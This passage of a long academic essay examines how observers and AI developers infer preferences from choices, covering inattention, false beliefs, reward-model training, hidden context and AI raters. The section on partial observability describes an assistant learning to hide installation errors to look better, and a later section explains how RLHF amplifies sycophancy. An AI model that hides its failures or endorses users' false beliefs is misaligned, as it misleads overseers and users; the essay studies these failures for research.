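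The model is also very permissive when there are few options. With three, it allows all 24 possible records, whereas the weak axiom allows only six. Removing an option from a pair leaves nothing to compare, so all the evidence comes from the choice on the full menu, and a single choice can't produce a contradiction. With four or more options, choices can contradict the model, for example by implying that someone prefers a to b and also b to a.

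The commuters have two options, so the method can't tell us anything about either of them from what they did.

Even a richer record might not tell us whether an agent failed to notice an option or noticed it and set it aside. A shopper who is unaware of a product satisfies the condition on attention, because she can't react to the loss of something she never knew was there. A shopper who deliberately ignores some products to save time can satisfy it too. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant 2008) discusses a procedure in which a traveller first rules out any hotel if another has more stars and costs less. If the Park beats the Station in this way, Tess might see all three hotels, rule out the Station, and reconsider it when the Park is full. The attention model counts a hotel she has ruled out as one she didn't notice. Similarly, it would treat Nora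 like a commuter who has learned to look away from people on the floor because he knows they might need him, though Murdoch would judge the two very differently.

The condition can also fail for ordinary reasons. If a shopper ignores a large carton that stands in front of a small jar, removing the carton may make her notice the jar. Her choice could then change even though she never considered the carton.

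An economist who doubts the condition can look for other evidence. Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest eye-tracking, brain scans and records of what people view online. Such data can show that Tess never opened the second page. They would be less useful for Nora, who may have looked at the man without realising that he needed help.

### Options as the agent sees them

So far, the observer and the agent have disagreed only about how many options there are. Rubinstein and Salant point out that people can also perceive the same option differently. One person may think of a red triangle as a triangle, while another thinks of it as something red.

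In one example, a decision-maker receives two candidates' files in alphabetical order and chooses the first because she likes whichever file is on top. She ignores what is in the files, but an observer might conclude that she prefers that candidate. We can extend the example to a manager who makes many such choices, taking Adams over Baker, Baker over Clark and Adams over Clark. Her choices satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference, so an economist can assign the candidates utilities of 2, 1 and 0, although she has no opinion about any of them.

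Rubinstein and Salant recommend recording more than the menu and the choice. If the economist notes the order of the files, or reverses it one morning, he will see that the manager now picks Clark. Order matters in more ordinary cases too. Someone who takes the first flat that is good enough may choose differently if she sees the flats in another order. But an economist has to suspect that order matters before he records it. If the manager had been going by the colour of the folders, a record of their order wouldn't have helped the economist.

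Dietrich and List's theory of reason-based choice can represent such differences. In the theory, each option is a bundle of properties, only some of which move the agent, and she ranks the bundles. Her preference between two options can change because different properties move her, even if her ranking of bundles stays the same. A property can also depend on the menu, so a polite guest can treat taking the last apple as leaving nothing for anyone else.

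Stopping at the station has at least two relevant properties. It makes a commuter late, and it gets help for someone who is ill. When Nora walks past, only the first influences her choice, so stopping looks to her like nothing more than a delay. If she learns that the man is ill, the second influences her too, and she prefers being late and helping him to being on time and leaving him there. She needn't have changed her mind about how much helping matters. We could describe Murdoch's mother-in-law similarly, by saying that D's openness began to influence M and D's accent stopped influencing her.

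This is a good reply to critics who say that a preference ranking can't capture how someone sees her options. The theory captures some of this by describing how the way she sees them produces the ranking. But it doesn't by itself explain why a property fails to move someone. The man's need moves neither Nora nor Carl as they walk past, so the list of properties that move them would be the same for both. We would also need to know that Carl has recognised his need and Nora hasn't. And someone has to put "gets help for someone who is ill" on the list of properties to begin with.

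### False beliefs and temptation

Computer scientists have faced the same problem in sequential tasks. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) modelled agents who have false beliefs or who abandon their plans. Their example was someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what he values.

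Evans and colleagues represented temptation with hyperbolic discounting. In a simple version, an outcome d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its value. A person would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to him now. But he would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, because those are worth about $3.44 and $3.23 to him now. When the thirtieth day comes, he changes his mind and takes the $100.

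In an example from Evans and colleagues, agents walk through a small grid of streets to find lunch. One sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. They call him naive because he didn't foresee that he would give in. Another reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. They call her sophisticated because she knew she would be tempted. An observer who assumes that agents plan well apart from random mistakes would have to treat both routes as mistakes. A program that allows for temptation can infer that both agents wanted to eat at the café.

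False beliefs can also explain a choice. Suppose the longer route also passes a closed noodle shop. The second walker may have taken that route to avoid doughnuts, or because she wanted noodles and believed the shop was open. Given the route she took, the program assigns a probability to each combination of tastes, beliefs, susceptibility to temptation and random error.

In one test, an agent ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, and this figure rose when the researchers had the program start by assuming that random error was less likely. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% also thought the agent preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points, so opinion may have been evenly divided. In another test, 120 people rated explanations of the walks, and the highest ratings went to explanations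 in which the agent gave in to temptation or avoided it. When other participants wrote explanations in their own words, the three most common kinds were also the three that the program rated highest.

These results are good evidence that people consider beliefs and temptation when they work out what someone wants, but weaker evidence that the program correctly infers what someone really wants. The walkers were figures on a map with no preferences of their own, so the researchers could compare the program's inferences only with other people's opinions. Evans and colleagues accept that the field needs another standard.

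### Mistaken beliefs about how things work

Patterns in people's mistakes can be evidence about their minds. Dietrich and List cite the linguist Noam Chomsky, who argued that children's grammatical errors don't look like random trial and error. Children hardly ever make certain possible mistakes, which suggests that something in their minds guides them. Similarly, an observer can ask what someone would have to believe for her mistakes to make sense.

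*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) applied this idea to people's beliefs about the effects of their actions. A driver who skids on ice may have steered well for a dry road. The method takes the person's goal as given and looks for physical rules under which her actions would have been nearly the best available. It then uses those rules to infer her goals in other tasks.

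In one simulation, an agent tried to move a point to a target as if inertia didn't exist, and kept overshooting. The program correctly inferred that the agent believed there was no inertia. In another, the agent was confused about which button moved it in which direction. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that the agent knew what the buttons did, failed to infer its reward. It succeeded when the researchers first estimated the agent's beliefs from tasks with known rewards. A method that tried to learn the beliefs and the reward together did better than chance, but much worse than estimating the beliefs first.

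Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, apparently because they underestimated gravity. Their actions would have made more sense in a slower game. The researchers built an assistant that inferred where each player expected the craft to go and steered it there. With its help, players landed successfully much more often. Their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7.

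This is one of the better demonstrations that a program can infer a false belief from behaviour, because the players reported that the craft now did what they meant. It isn't conclusive, since nobody knew what the players believed about the physics. The assistant also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might have made the game easier whatever they believed.

The researchers could infer these beliefs because they already knew what the players wanted, having told them to land between the flags. But one task isn't enough, because if somebody always tries to reach the same place, anything she does is consistent with a belief that every action will take her there. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks with different known goals, and in some experiments assumed that people's beliefs are fairly close to the truth. In principle their method can also work when the goals are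 unknown, but they found that the right beliefs were then usually too hard to learn.

They also assumed that a player's beliefs stay the same while the program observes her, though people often learn as they go. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone improve at a task and tries to infer her reward. It proves that some methods have guarantees under particular assumptions about how she learns, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

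### When the observer's list of options is wrong

In Nora's case, the observer lists an option that she doesn't. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging and doesn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

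They used simulated people to measure how harmful such errors are. The simulated people demonstrated routes across a 20-by-20 grid with patches of lava. Each chose the best route from her own list, and the robot interpreted her choice using a different list. Regret was the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real list, so negative regret means the error helped. There were 24 cases of each type.

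| Best route overall | Robot's list compared with the person's | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | Shorter, with no extra routes | 0.04 |
| On both lists | Longer, with none missing | −0.04 |
| On both lists | Some extra, some missing | −0.001 |
| Only on the robot's list | Longer, with none missing | 0.228 |
| Only on the robot's list | Some extra, some missing | 2.059 |

In every row the median regret was zero, so a wrong list usually made no difference to how well the robot did. The large average in the last row comes from a few cases of very high regret, up to 24.7. The first two rows mirror each other because the researchers drew the lists at random, so swapping the person's list with the robot's turns each harmful case into an equally helpful one. Real oversights aren't random in this way. When Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who considered only routes that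 ended at the goal, and so missed one that avoided the lava, the regret was 0.666.

The most serious errors occur when the person chooses what is, by her own standards, the worst option on the robot's list. The robot then infers the opposite of what she wants. In one example, a person who disliked both lava and delay had only poor routes to choose from, and the robot concluded that she was trying to spend as long as possible in as much lava as possible.

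Freedman and colleagues suggest giving robots long lists of what people could have done, because leaving out some of a person's options carries the greatest risk. This advice doesn't help with Nora. If she would have wanted to help the man, then stopping was the best option and was only on the observer's list, which puts her in the fourth row of the table. A complete reversal is normally impossible in that row, because a person with at least two options will pick one that beats another, and both are on the robot's list. But Nora's only option was walking on, which by her own standards was the worst thing on the observer's list, so he inferred the opposite of what she cared about.

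### When the observer lacks the right feature

An observer can also list every option and still leave out what someone likes about them. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a household robot that carries a cup across a room. Its owner wants it to keep the cup close to the table, so she pushes its arm down. But the robot's program cannot represent a preference about distance from the table, so it can only look for the best explanation of the push among the preferences it can represent.

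Their solution uses β, their name for the number that measures how reliably someone picks better actions (α in the discussion of Ines). Programmers usually fix this number in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it along with the person's preferences. If the owner's push fits poorly with every preference the program can represent, the program estimates a low β for all of them and learns little from the push. This is much safer than confidently accepting the least bad explanation. They tested the approach on a robot arm, using both demonstrations and physical corrections.

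A low β doesn't identify the missing feature, and the program gives a low value both to a clumsy person and to a careful one whose concern isn't on its list. Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge the opposite error. A person may want something the program can't represent, but one of its available preferences may explain her action fairly well, so the program treats the difference as slight noise. They expect this to happen more often as programs can represent more preferences, because one of them will nearly fit. Only a lot of varied input from her would eventually expose the mistake.

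For example, an observer of M, the mother-in-law, might be unable to explain her later fondness for D if he could represent only how well-mannered and well-dressed a visitor is. He could at least conclude that his model was missing something, which is better than deciding that M had started to like bad manners. But he still wouldn't know that she now sees D as spontaneous.

### Judging what one can't fully see

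People sometimes give feedback on an AI system by comparing two records of its behaviour. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied what happens when these evaluators see only part of what the system did. They assumed that an evaluator prefers record o to record o′ with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(V(o) − V(o′)))).

V(o) is the average value of everything that might have produced the record, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each possibility is.

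In their example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 2 to the evaluator, a failure with a visible error −1, and a failure with a hidden error −2. When she sees a clean log, she thinks it 75% likely that the installation worked and 25% likely that the assistant hid an error. A clean log is therefore worth 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−2) = 1 to her, which is 2 more than a log showing an error. If β is 1, she prefers the clean log 88% of the time. If she could see that the assistant had hidden an error, she would prefer the hidden failure to the visible one only 27% of the time.

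A program that assumes she saw everything will infer that she likes it when the assistant hides its errors. An assistant trained to maximise the inferred value then learns to hide them. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the assistant makes its performance look better than it is. They also describe overjustification, in which the assistant accepts a worse result to make a good impression, for instance by producing needlessly long logs. They proved that when each course of events always produces the same record, any policy that training on such feedback leads to will show at least one of these faults if it is worse than the best policy.

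The obvious remedy is to include the evaluator's beliefs in the model. If the model includes her estimate of a 25% chance of a hidden error, the program no longer has to infer that she wanted one. This improved performance in small experiments. But Lang and colleagues also proved that knowing her beliefs exactly isn't always enough to identify her values. In some cases it determines them up to a constant, and in others it leaves so much ambiguity that the system could do arbitrarily badly.

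For instance, suppose a second evaluator in the installation example doesn't care whether the software works, as long as the log is clean. For him a successful installation and a hidden failure are both worth 1, and a visible failure is worth −1. A clean log is then worth 1 to him, as it is to the first evaluator. The two have the same beliefs, so when they compare records they make each choice with the same probability. He resembles the manager who always picks the top file. The program can distinguish him from the first evaluator only if some of the records they compare make a successful installation more or less likely.

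### The two commuters again

In the simpler station case, a follow-up can help. Suppose an observer initially thinks a commuter is equally likely to be like Nora or like Carl. Someone like Nora, who hasn't seen the need, walks on with probability 1. Someone like Carl, who has seen it but isn't concerned, walks on with probability 0.9, since he might occasionally stop. A stranger then tells the commuter that the man is ill. Someone like Nora now stops with probability 0.8, and someone like Carl with probability 0.1.

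If the commuter walks on and then stops after hearing this, the probability that she hadn't seen the need is

(0.5 × 1 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.4 / 0.445 ≈ 0.90.

| What the observer has seen | Had not seen the need | Saw it without concern |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Walks on | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Walks on, then stops when told | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Walks on, and walks on again when told | 0.20 | 0.80 |

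The observer learns almost nothing from seeing the commuter walk on, but he learns a lot from what she does after the stranger speaks, without having to ask her what she saw. This answers the claim that perception leaves no trace in choices, since the trace appears when someone changes what the agent knows and keeps everything else the same.

But it is hard to keep everything else the same. Carl may stop because a stranger is now watching him. If this raises his chance of stopping from 0.1 to 0.4, the probability in the third row falls from 0.90 to 0.69. The observer has also left out the parent who wanted to stop but had to collect a child from nursery. This parent already knew the man was ill. If the parent's probabilities of stopping are the same as Carl's, and all three types are equally likely at first, a commuter who walks on twice has a 45% chance each of being like Carl or like the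 parent. The observer would need another test to tell them apart, such as offering to collect the child.

Better experiments can deal with these problems. But the calculation also assumes that the observer already has the concept "in need". He used it to define the two types of commuter and to choose what the stranger should say. Suppose he could describe the man only as lying down, wearing a brown coat, with his eyes closed. Nora may have noticed all of that, so by his standards she noticed everything and walked on anyway. When she turned back after the stranger spoke, he might conclude that she likes doing what strangers suggest.

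He could test different sentences on hundreds of commuters. He would find that "he's ill" and "he's hurt" make many of them stop, while "he's asleep" and "his coat is brown" don't. He could then predict how commuters would respond to those sentences in future. But the next day he might see a woman standing still, reading the same letter over and over. To work out whether the people who pass her have missed something, he first has to judge whether she needs help.

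## What pairwise comparisons teach a language model

The observer at the station needed the concept "in need" before he could tell what commuters had missed. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often try to avoid specifying such concepts. They show a person two answers to the same question and ask which is better. She can judge however she likes, and the developers record only her choice.

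Pairwise comparisons are appealing because someone who can't write a good condolence letter, or say what makes one good, may still recognise the better of two. But her choice depends on what she noticed, believed and wanted, and the record doesn't separate these influences.

### From picks to scores

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first train a language model on good examples of the task. They then ask people to choose between pairs of its answers, and use these choices to fit a second program, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well.

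To get from picks to scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose. They usually take it from the Bradley-Terry model, which has the same form as the rule for the evaluator who compared installation logs:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If two answers, A and B, have the same score, a rater is equally likely to pick either. If A scores 1 point higher, she picks it 73% of the time. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded picks as probable as possible.

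Only differences in score between answers to the same question affect the probability that one is chosen over another. Adding 10 to the score of every answer about tax would leave all these probabilities unchanged, so we can't conclude from the raw scores that a poem was better than some tax advice. The highest-scoring answer to a question may also be only the least bad one.

In the last stage, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those it was fitted to. If λ is the weight of this penalty, the ideal result is a model in which

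new probability of y is proportional to (starting probability of y) × e^(r(y)/λ).

Rafailov and colleagues used this equation in reverse. If scores determine how the probabilities should change, we can work out the scores from the change:

r(y) = λ log(new probability of y / starting probability of y) + c.

The constant c is the same for every answer to a question, so it disappears when we subtract one score from another. Developers can therefore substitute this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjust the language model directly to fit the picks, which is called direct preference optimisation. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that this makes training simpler and more stable by removing the need for a separate reward model and reinforcement learning. In the original tests, on models with up to six billion adjustable numbers, the method did at least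 as well as the older one.

Both methods still assume that each answer has a hidden score, and that a rater picks the higher-scoring answer more reliably as the gap between the two scores grows.

### How an oversight becomes a score

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a short account of the first Moon landing. Answer A is beautifully written but claims that Neil Armstrong and Michael Collins walked on the surface. Answer B is clumsy but correctly names Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin. Every rater cares more about truth than style. But 60% of them don't notice the mistake, and they pick A with probability 0.9. The other 40% notice it and pick B with probability 0.9. A therefore wins

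0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

of the comparisons. The scores that fit this best put A ahead by log(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32. The answer with the error gets the higher score, although everyone who compared the two would rather have had the truth.

| Raters who miss the error | Comparisons A wins | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | −2.20 |
| 30% | 34% | −0.66 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 58% | 0.32 |
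| 100% | 90% | 2.20 |

The raters have the same values in every row. Hiring more people like them would only give a more precise estimate of the 58%.

A different crowd could produce the same record. Suppose everyone notices the mistake, but 60% don't mind it and pick A, the better-written answer, with probability 0.9, while the rest pick the accurate one with probability 0.9. A again wins 58% of comparisons and scores 0.32 higher. Most of the first crowd resemble Nora, and most of the second resemble Carl. A developer who wanted to give people what they care about would correct the mistake for the first crowd, but might leave it in for most of the second.

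Training can make a model almost always give an answer that only a narrow majority of raters preferred. If the starting model gives A and B equally often and λ is 1, the trained model gives A 58% of the time, which matches the split among the raters. If λ is 0.1, it gives A about 96% of the time. Four in ten raters knew who had walked on the Moon, but the chatbot's users would rarely see the correct answer.

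### Influences missing from the data

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' picks but isn't available to the reward model. In the Moon example, the hidden context is whether a rater noticed the mistake. It could also be who the rater is, what instructions she had, or a passing lapse of judgement.

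"Distributional Preference Learning" proves that when raters' picks depend on context hidden from the reward model, the model ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from a well-known voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that raters prefer it to the other answers. If there are only two answers, the one that wins more often gets the higher score. With three or more, an answer that most raters prefer to each of the others can still score lower than one of them.

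Suppose developers add answer C, which is accurate but even clumsier than B. Raters who miss the mistake in A judge by style, so they prefer A to B and B to C. Raters who notice it prefer B to C and C to A. In each comparison, a rater has a 0.9 probability of picking the answer she prefers.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 58% | 58% | 58% |
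| B | 42% | | 90% | 66% |
| C | 42% | 10% | | 26% |

B, the accurate answer, now scores higher than A, although A still wins when raters compare the two. No rater has changed her mind about either answer. B moved ahead only because the developers happened to include a worse version of it. Like the polite guest's choice of an apple, the ranking of A and B depends on what else is available, but here no rater has a reason for the change.

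The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real reward models are trained on relatively few pairs and have to generalise to new answers, so their scores may not follow the Borda count exactly. In a small simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the learned scores stayed close to the Borda count.

Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and can mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for their studies. Suppose this information is worth 10 points to the 20% of users who have low incomes and −1 to the other 80%, who find it a slight nuisance. The average is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, so the chatbot should include it. But 80% of users pick the answer without it, so the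 chatbot learns to leave it out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The ranking is correct if hidden context acts like the same kind of random noise on every answer, but an oversight usually doesn't act that way. For example, missing the mistake about Collins makes A look better without changing how B looks.

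They also tested a real case of hidden context. A public dataset from the AI company Anthropic combines comparisons in which raters picked the more helpful and honest answer with comparisons in which they picked the less harmful one. A reward model fitted to both gets no information about which question a rater was answering. The researchers tested it on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, and counted how often it scored a harmful answer above a safe one. They also measured how often its scores matched raters' judgments about which answers to ordinary questions were more helpful.

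| Comparisons used | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model gave the harmful answer a higher score in a quarter of cases, although raters asked about harm had been told to avoid such answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues then fitted models that gave each answer a range of possible scores. In one version, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combination, which suggested that something outside the answers was affecting the picks. When they ranked answers by a score near the bottom of each range, their best model preferred the harmful answer only 13.4% of the time and was nearly as good at judging helpfulness. These results describe how reward models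 ranked ready-made answers, and a chatbot trained with those reward models might behave differently.

A wide range of scores can be a sign that raters are responding to something developers haven't recorded, but it doesn't show what that is. The two crowds in the Moon example would produce the same range, so developers would still have to find out whether people had missed the mistake or hadn't minded it.

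### Judging results or judging decisions

Even raters who notice the same things can mean different things by "better". Suppose a man asks a chatbot about his chest pain. One answer is that he has pulled a muscle, which happens to be true, and another is that he should see a doctor at once. A rater who judges by results may prefer the first, while one who judges by what anyone could have known at the time will prefer the second.

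*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) studies this difference in tasks with several steps. Researchers usually assume that people compare two clips of behaviour by adding up the rewards in each. If a delivery van loses a point with every move, a clip of it driving two squares towards its destination and a clip of it driving two squares away both total −2, so on this assumption people should have no preference between them.

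Knox and colleagues proposed that people's preferences depend on regret, which measures how much worse the van's decisions were than the best ones available. The van that drove away has wasted four moves, two going out and two coming back, while the other has wasted none. With regrets of 4 and 0, the logistic formula predicts a 98% chance that people will prefer the van that wasted none.

To test this, they taught people recruited online the rules of a delivery game, such as gaining 50 points for reaching the destination and losing 50 for hitting a sheep. After removing participants who hadn't understood the task, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. Regret predicted these better than total reward, with an average error of 0.57 against 0.62, where guessing would give 0.69. The regret model typically gave the option a person picked a probability of roughly 57%, and the total-reward model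 54%. The improvement is modest, and both models left most of the variation in people's picks unexplained.

A follow-up paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), examines why the usual assumption works as well as it does. If people judge decisions but developers assume that they judge results, the fitted scores measure how good each decision was. Using these scores as rewards is a form of the reward shaping described in the museum example. The best behaviour stays the same if the scores are exact, but if they contain errors, an agent may learn to avoid finishing its task or to finish it too soon.

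At present, this affects language models less than it affects robots. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) point out that most comparisons for language models concern a single answer, which largely removes the difference between the two assumptions. They expect the difference to matter more when developers train models on longer tasks.

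A more general problem is that a reward model's scores depend partly on the wording of the question raters are asked. In their experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed some people the total reward or regret of each clip, trained others to judge by one of the two, and changed only the wording of the question for a third group. Each method moved people's choices significantly closer to at least one of the researchers' target models, without any attempt to change what people valued. The researchers also cite work suggesting that raters' judgements are more like answers to a survey than observations of stable preferences.

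### When raters reward agreement

Suppose a user writes, "Tell me about Michael Collins's walk on the Moon." A chatbot that describes the walk, which never happened, is being sycophantic, meaning that it endorses the user's false belief. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites several studies in which such behaviour became more common after training on people's preferences, and sets out to explain why.

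In the idealised version of this training, agreement with false claims provably increases exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(r/λ) than correcting ones. Because this value rises steeply with the score r, a few flattering answers with very high scores can increase agreement even if corrections score higher on average.

The size of the increase depends on how often the starting model agrees. Suppose agreeing answers score 0.32 more than corrections, as in the Moon example, and λ is 0.1. A model that starts by agreeing 30% of the time ends up agreeing more than 90% of the time. A model that starts at 0.1%, because it is almost certain that Collins stayed in orbit, ends up agreeing only 2% to 3% of the time. Biased raters therefore do the most harm on questions the model was unsure about.

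Some developers skip the last stage of training and instead have the model write several answers, then show the user the one with the highest score. The size of the gap between scores then hardly matters. If each of ten answers is equally likely to agree with the user or correct him, and agreeing answers always score slightly higher, he will see a correction only when all ten are corrections, which happens about once in a thousand times.

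Shapira and colleagues ran experiments with several models, datasets and ways of adding bias to the data. They found that higher scores for agreement were common and changed the models' behaviour in every set-up they considered. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but weaker evidence of how biased ordinary raters are, because the researchers introduced some of the bias themselves. On rater bias, *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites an earlier study by Sharma and colleagues, in which raters chose sycophantic answers over correct ones at significant rates. Long or confident answers could score higher in the same way if raters take length or confidence as a sign of knowledge.

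*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* also claims that no amount of preference data can solve the problem, because a single pick can't express everything a person values. This claim is too strong. If only 30% of raters miss the mistake about Collins, comparisons favour the accurate answer, and a developer could get the share that low by showing raters a reliable source. More data doesn't help when most of the new raters make the same mistake as the old ones.

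Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing agreement just enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. To apply the penalty, someone has to identify the answers that endorse a false claim. The raters' picks can't be used for this, because those picks led to the answers' high scores.

### Replacing the raters

Developers can also ask another language model which answer is better. Rafailov and colleagues mention systems in which people write only a set of guidelines and a language model produces the comparisons. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) found language models used this way in many of the research papers it reviewed. A common justification was that human raters are unreliable, slow or expensive. Some researchers used no human input to decide what counts as a good answer. The reviewed papers appeared between 2016 and 2024, so they show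 that AI feedback had become an established research method, but not how far it has replaced human raters in 2026.

An AI rater may notice mistakes that people miss, but using a single model as the rater removes a useful warning. Because 40% of the human raters noticed the error about Collins, a developer could see from the disagreement that something was wrong. If one AI rater always misses the error and picks A with probability 0.9, A scores 2.2 points more than B, and the picks look like those of people with good reason to agree.

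Smart and colleagues mainly wanted to know what researchers mean by "values". They began with four influential papers on training language models and other systems from human feedback, and collected 576 papers that cited them. They sorted these by number of citations and kept 94 that dealt with value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values. Two of the five annotators read each paper and answered a list of questions about it. The last column below gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between annotators, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

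| Finding | Share of papers | Annotators agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't define or describe values | 79% | 75.1% | 0.22 |
| Lets preferences stand in for values | 82% | 85.5% | 0.47 |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84.2% | 0.37 |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 88.8% | 0.54 |
| Treats values as unchanging | 53% | 51.0% | 0.13 |
| Describes values thinly, without social context | 66% | 52.8% | 0.24 |

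Smart and colleagues report average agreement of about 85%, but the figures they list for fifteen questions average about 70%. When nearly all the papers get the same answer, kappa can be low even if annotators usually agree, so the figures on preferences and utility are more reliable than they look. The last two rows are much less reliable because the annotators disagreed about nearly half the papers.

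Three of the four original papers mention human preferences or human feedback in their titles, so researchers who cite them are likely to work with preferences too. The review is good evidence about this influential line of research, but the 82% may not hold for value alignment research in general.

It is also unclear how far the 87% reflects researchers' beliefs. Smart and colleagues argue, as Tan Zhi-Xuan and others did before them, that the field has adopted a narrow economic view of people. But they acknowledge that utility maximisation is built into reinforcement learning from human feedback. An engineer can use a method that maximises a score without believing that people's values work that way.

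### What the defence of comparisons needs

Some of the researchers in the review were modest about what they had measured. Smart and colleagues quote a 2022 paper by Ouyang and others, who trained a version of GPT-3 to follow instructions. Ouyang's team wrote that their procedure fitted the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)", not to human values in any broader sense.

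A defender of comparisons can point out that they take relatively little effort to collect, because people often find it easier to compare answers than to write expert ones, as Rafailov and colleagues note. Comparisons also seem to work. Knox and colleagues think the usual assumption about raters is wrong, but they still called the method "remarkably effective" and credited it with some of the most capable language models of 2023. The defender can add that a chatbot only has to behave well, which doesn't require a complete account of what anyone values.

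Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes minimalist from maximalist alignment. Minimalist alignment ties an AI system to some plausible scheme of human values and avoids unsafe results, while maximalist alignment aims at the correct or best scheme for a whole society. If the defender wants only minimalist alignment, they can accept that comparisons miss much of what raters care about. But Gabriel thinks we may eventually need more than that, because a system can be safe and still be far from what we want.

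The defence doesn't depend on the constitutive claim that choices make things valuable. A developer can think accuracy matters whatever the raters pick, and hire them because they often recognise it. The defence doesn't depend on the representational claim either, since a score can steer a chatbot away from insults without capturing everything people find wrong with insults.

She does need a limited form of the evidential claim. Raters' picks must be good enough evidence of which answers are better on the questions people will ask the chatbot, though they don't have to reveal the raters' whole outlook. This is often plausible, since most raters will notice that an answer is rude or ignores the question. But it is false in the Moon example, where most raters miss the mistake.

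The developer also needs to know which kind of case she is dealing with. Gabriel argues that AI "cannot be made ethical just by learning from people's existing choices", because people can be mistaken. If the developer hires historians to compare answers about Apollo 11, she will probably get better data. But she has already decided that accuracy matters more than style here, and that historians are more likely to see what is wrong. Like the observers in the museum, she relies on a judgement that she didn't get from the choices.

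Success in practice supports her only if the test is independent of the raters. Developers could compare the trained chatbot with the old one by asking people similar to the raters which answers they prefer. A chatbot that always gave answer A would beat one that always gave answer B in 58% of comparisons, which would look like an improvement. Some questions allow a better test, because a developer can look up who walked on the Moon, run a program to see whether it works, or check a proof by computer.

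The developer has no such test for a condolence letter. Suppose one letter is warm and graceful but keeps returning to the writer's own grief, while another is awkward but mentions something the dead man once did for a neighbour. Most raters may prefer the first. Some of them would change their minds if a colleague pointed out how little it says about the dead man, while others would say they had noticed that and found it touching. Both groups originally picked the same letter, so the developer has to ask them what they saw to tell them apart.

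## Learning reasons and ways of seeing instead of choices

If the developer asks her raters what they saw in the two letters, she learns things she couldn't learn from their picks alone. Several researchers want to build AI systems on this kind of information.

### Where preferences come from

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. A preference ranking doesn't include these reasons, so a system that has only the ranking is unlikely to predict what someone would want from new options in a way she would endorse. Smart and colleagues found that most of the 94 papers they reviewed used preferences in place of values, a practice Zhi-Xuan's group wants to end.

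They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options under several concepts, such as warmth or honesty. She then weighs these evaluations against each other as far as she can, in a way that depends on the context. Finally, she acts on the resulting ranking, which may have gaps.

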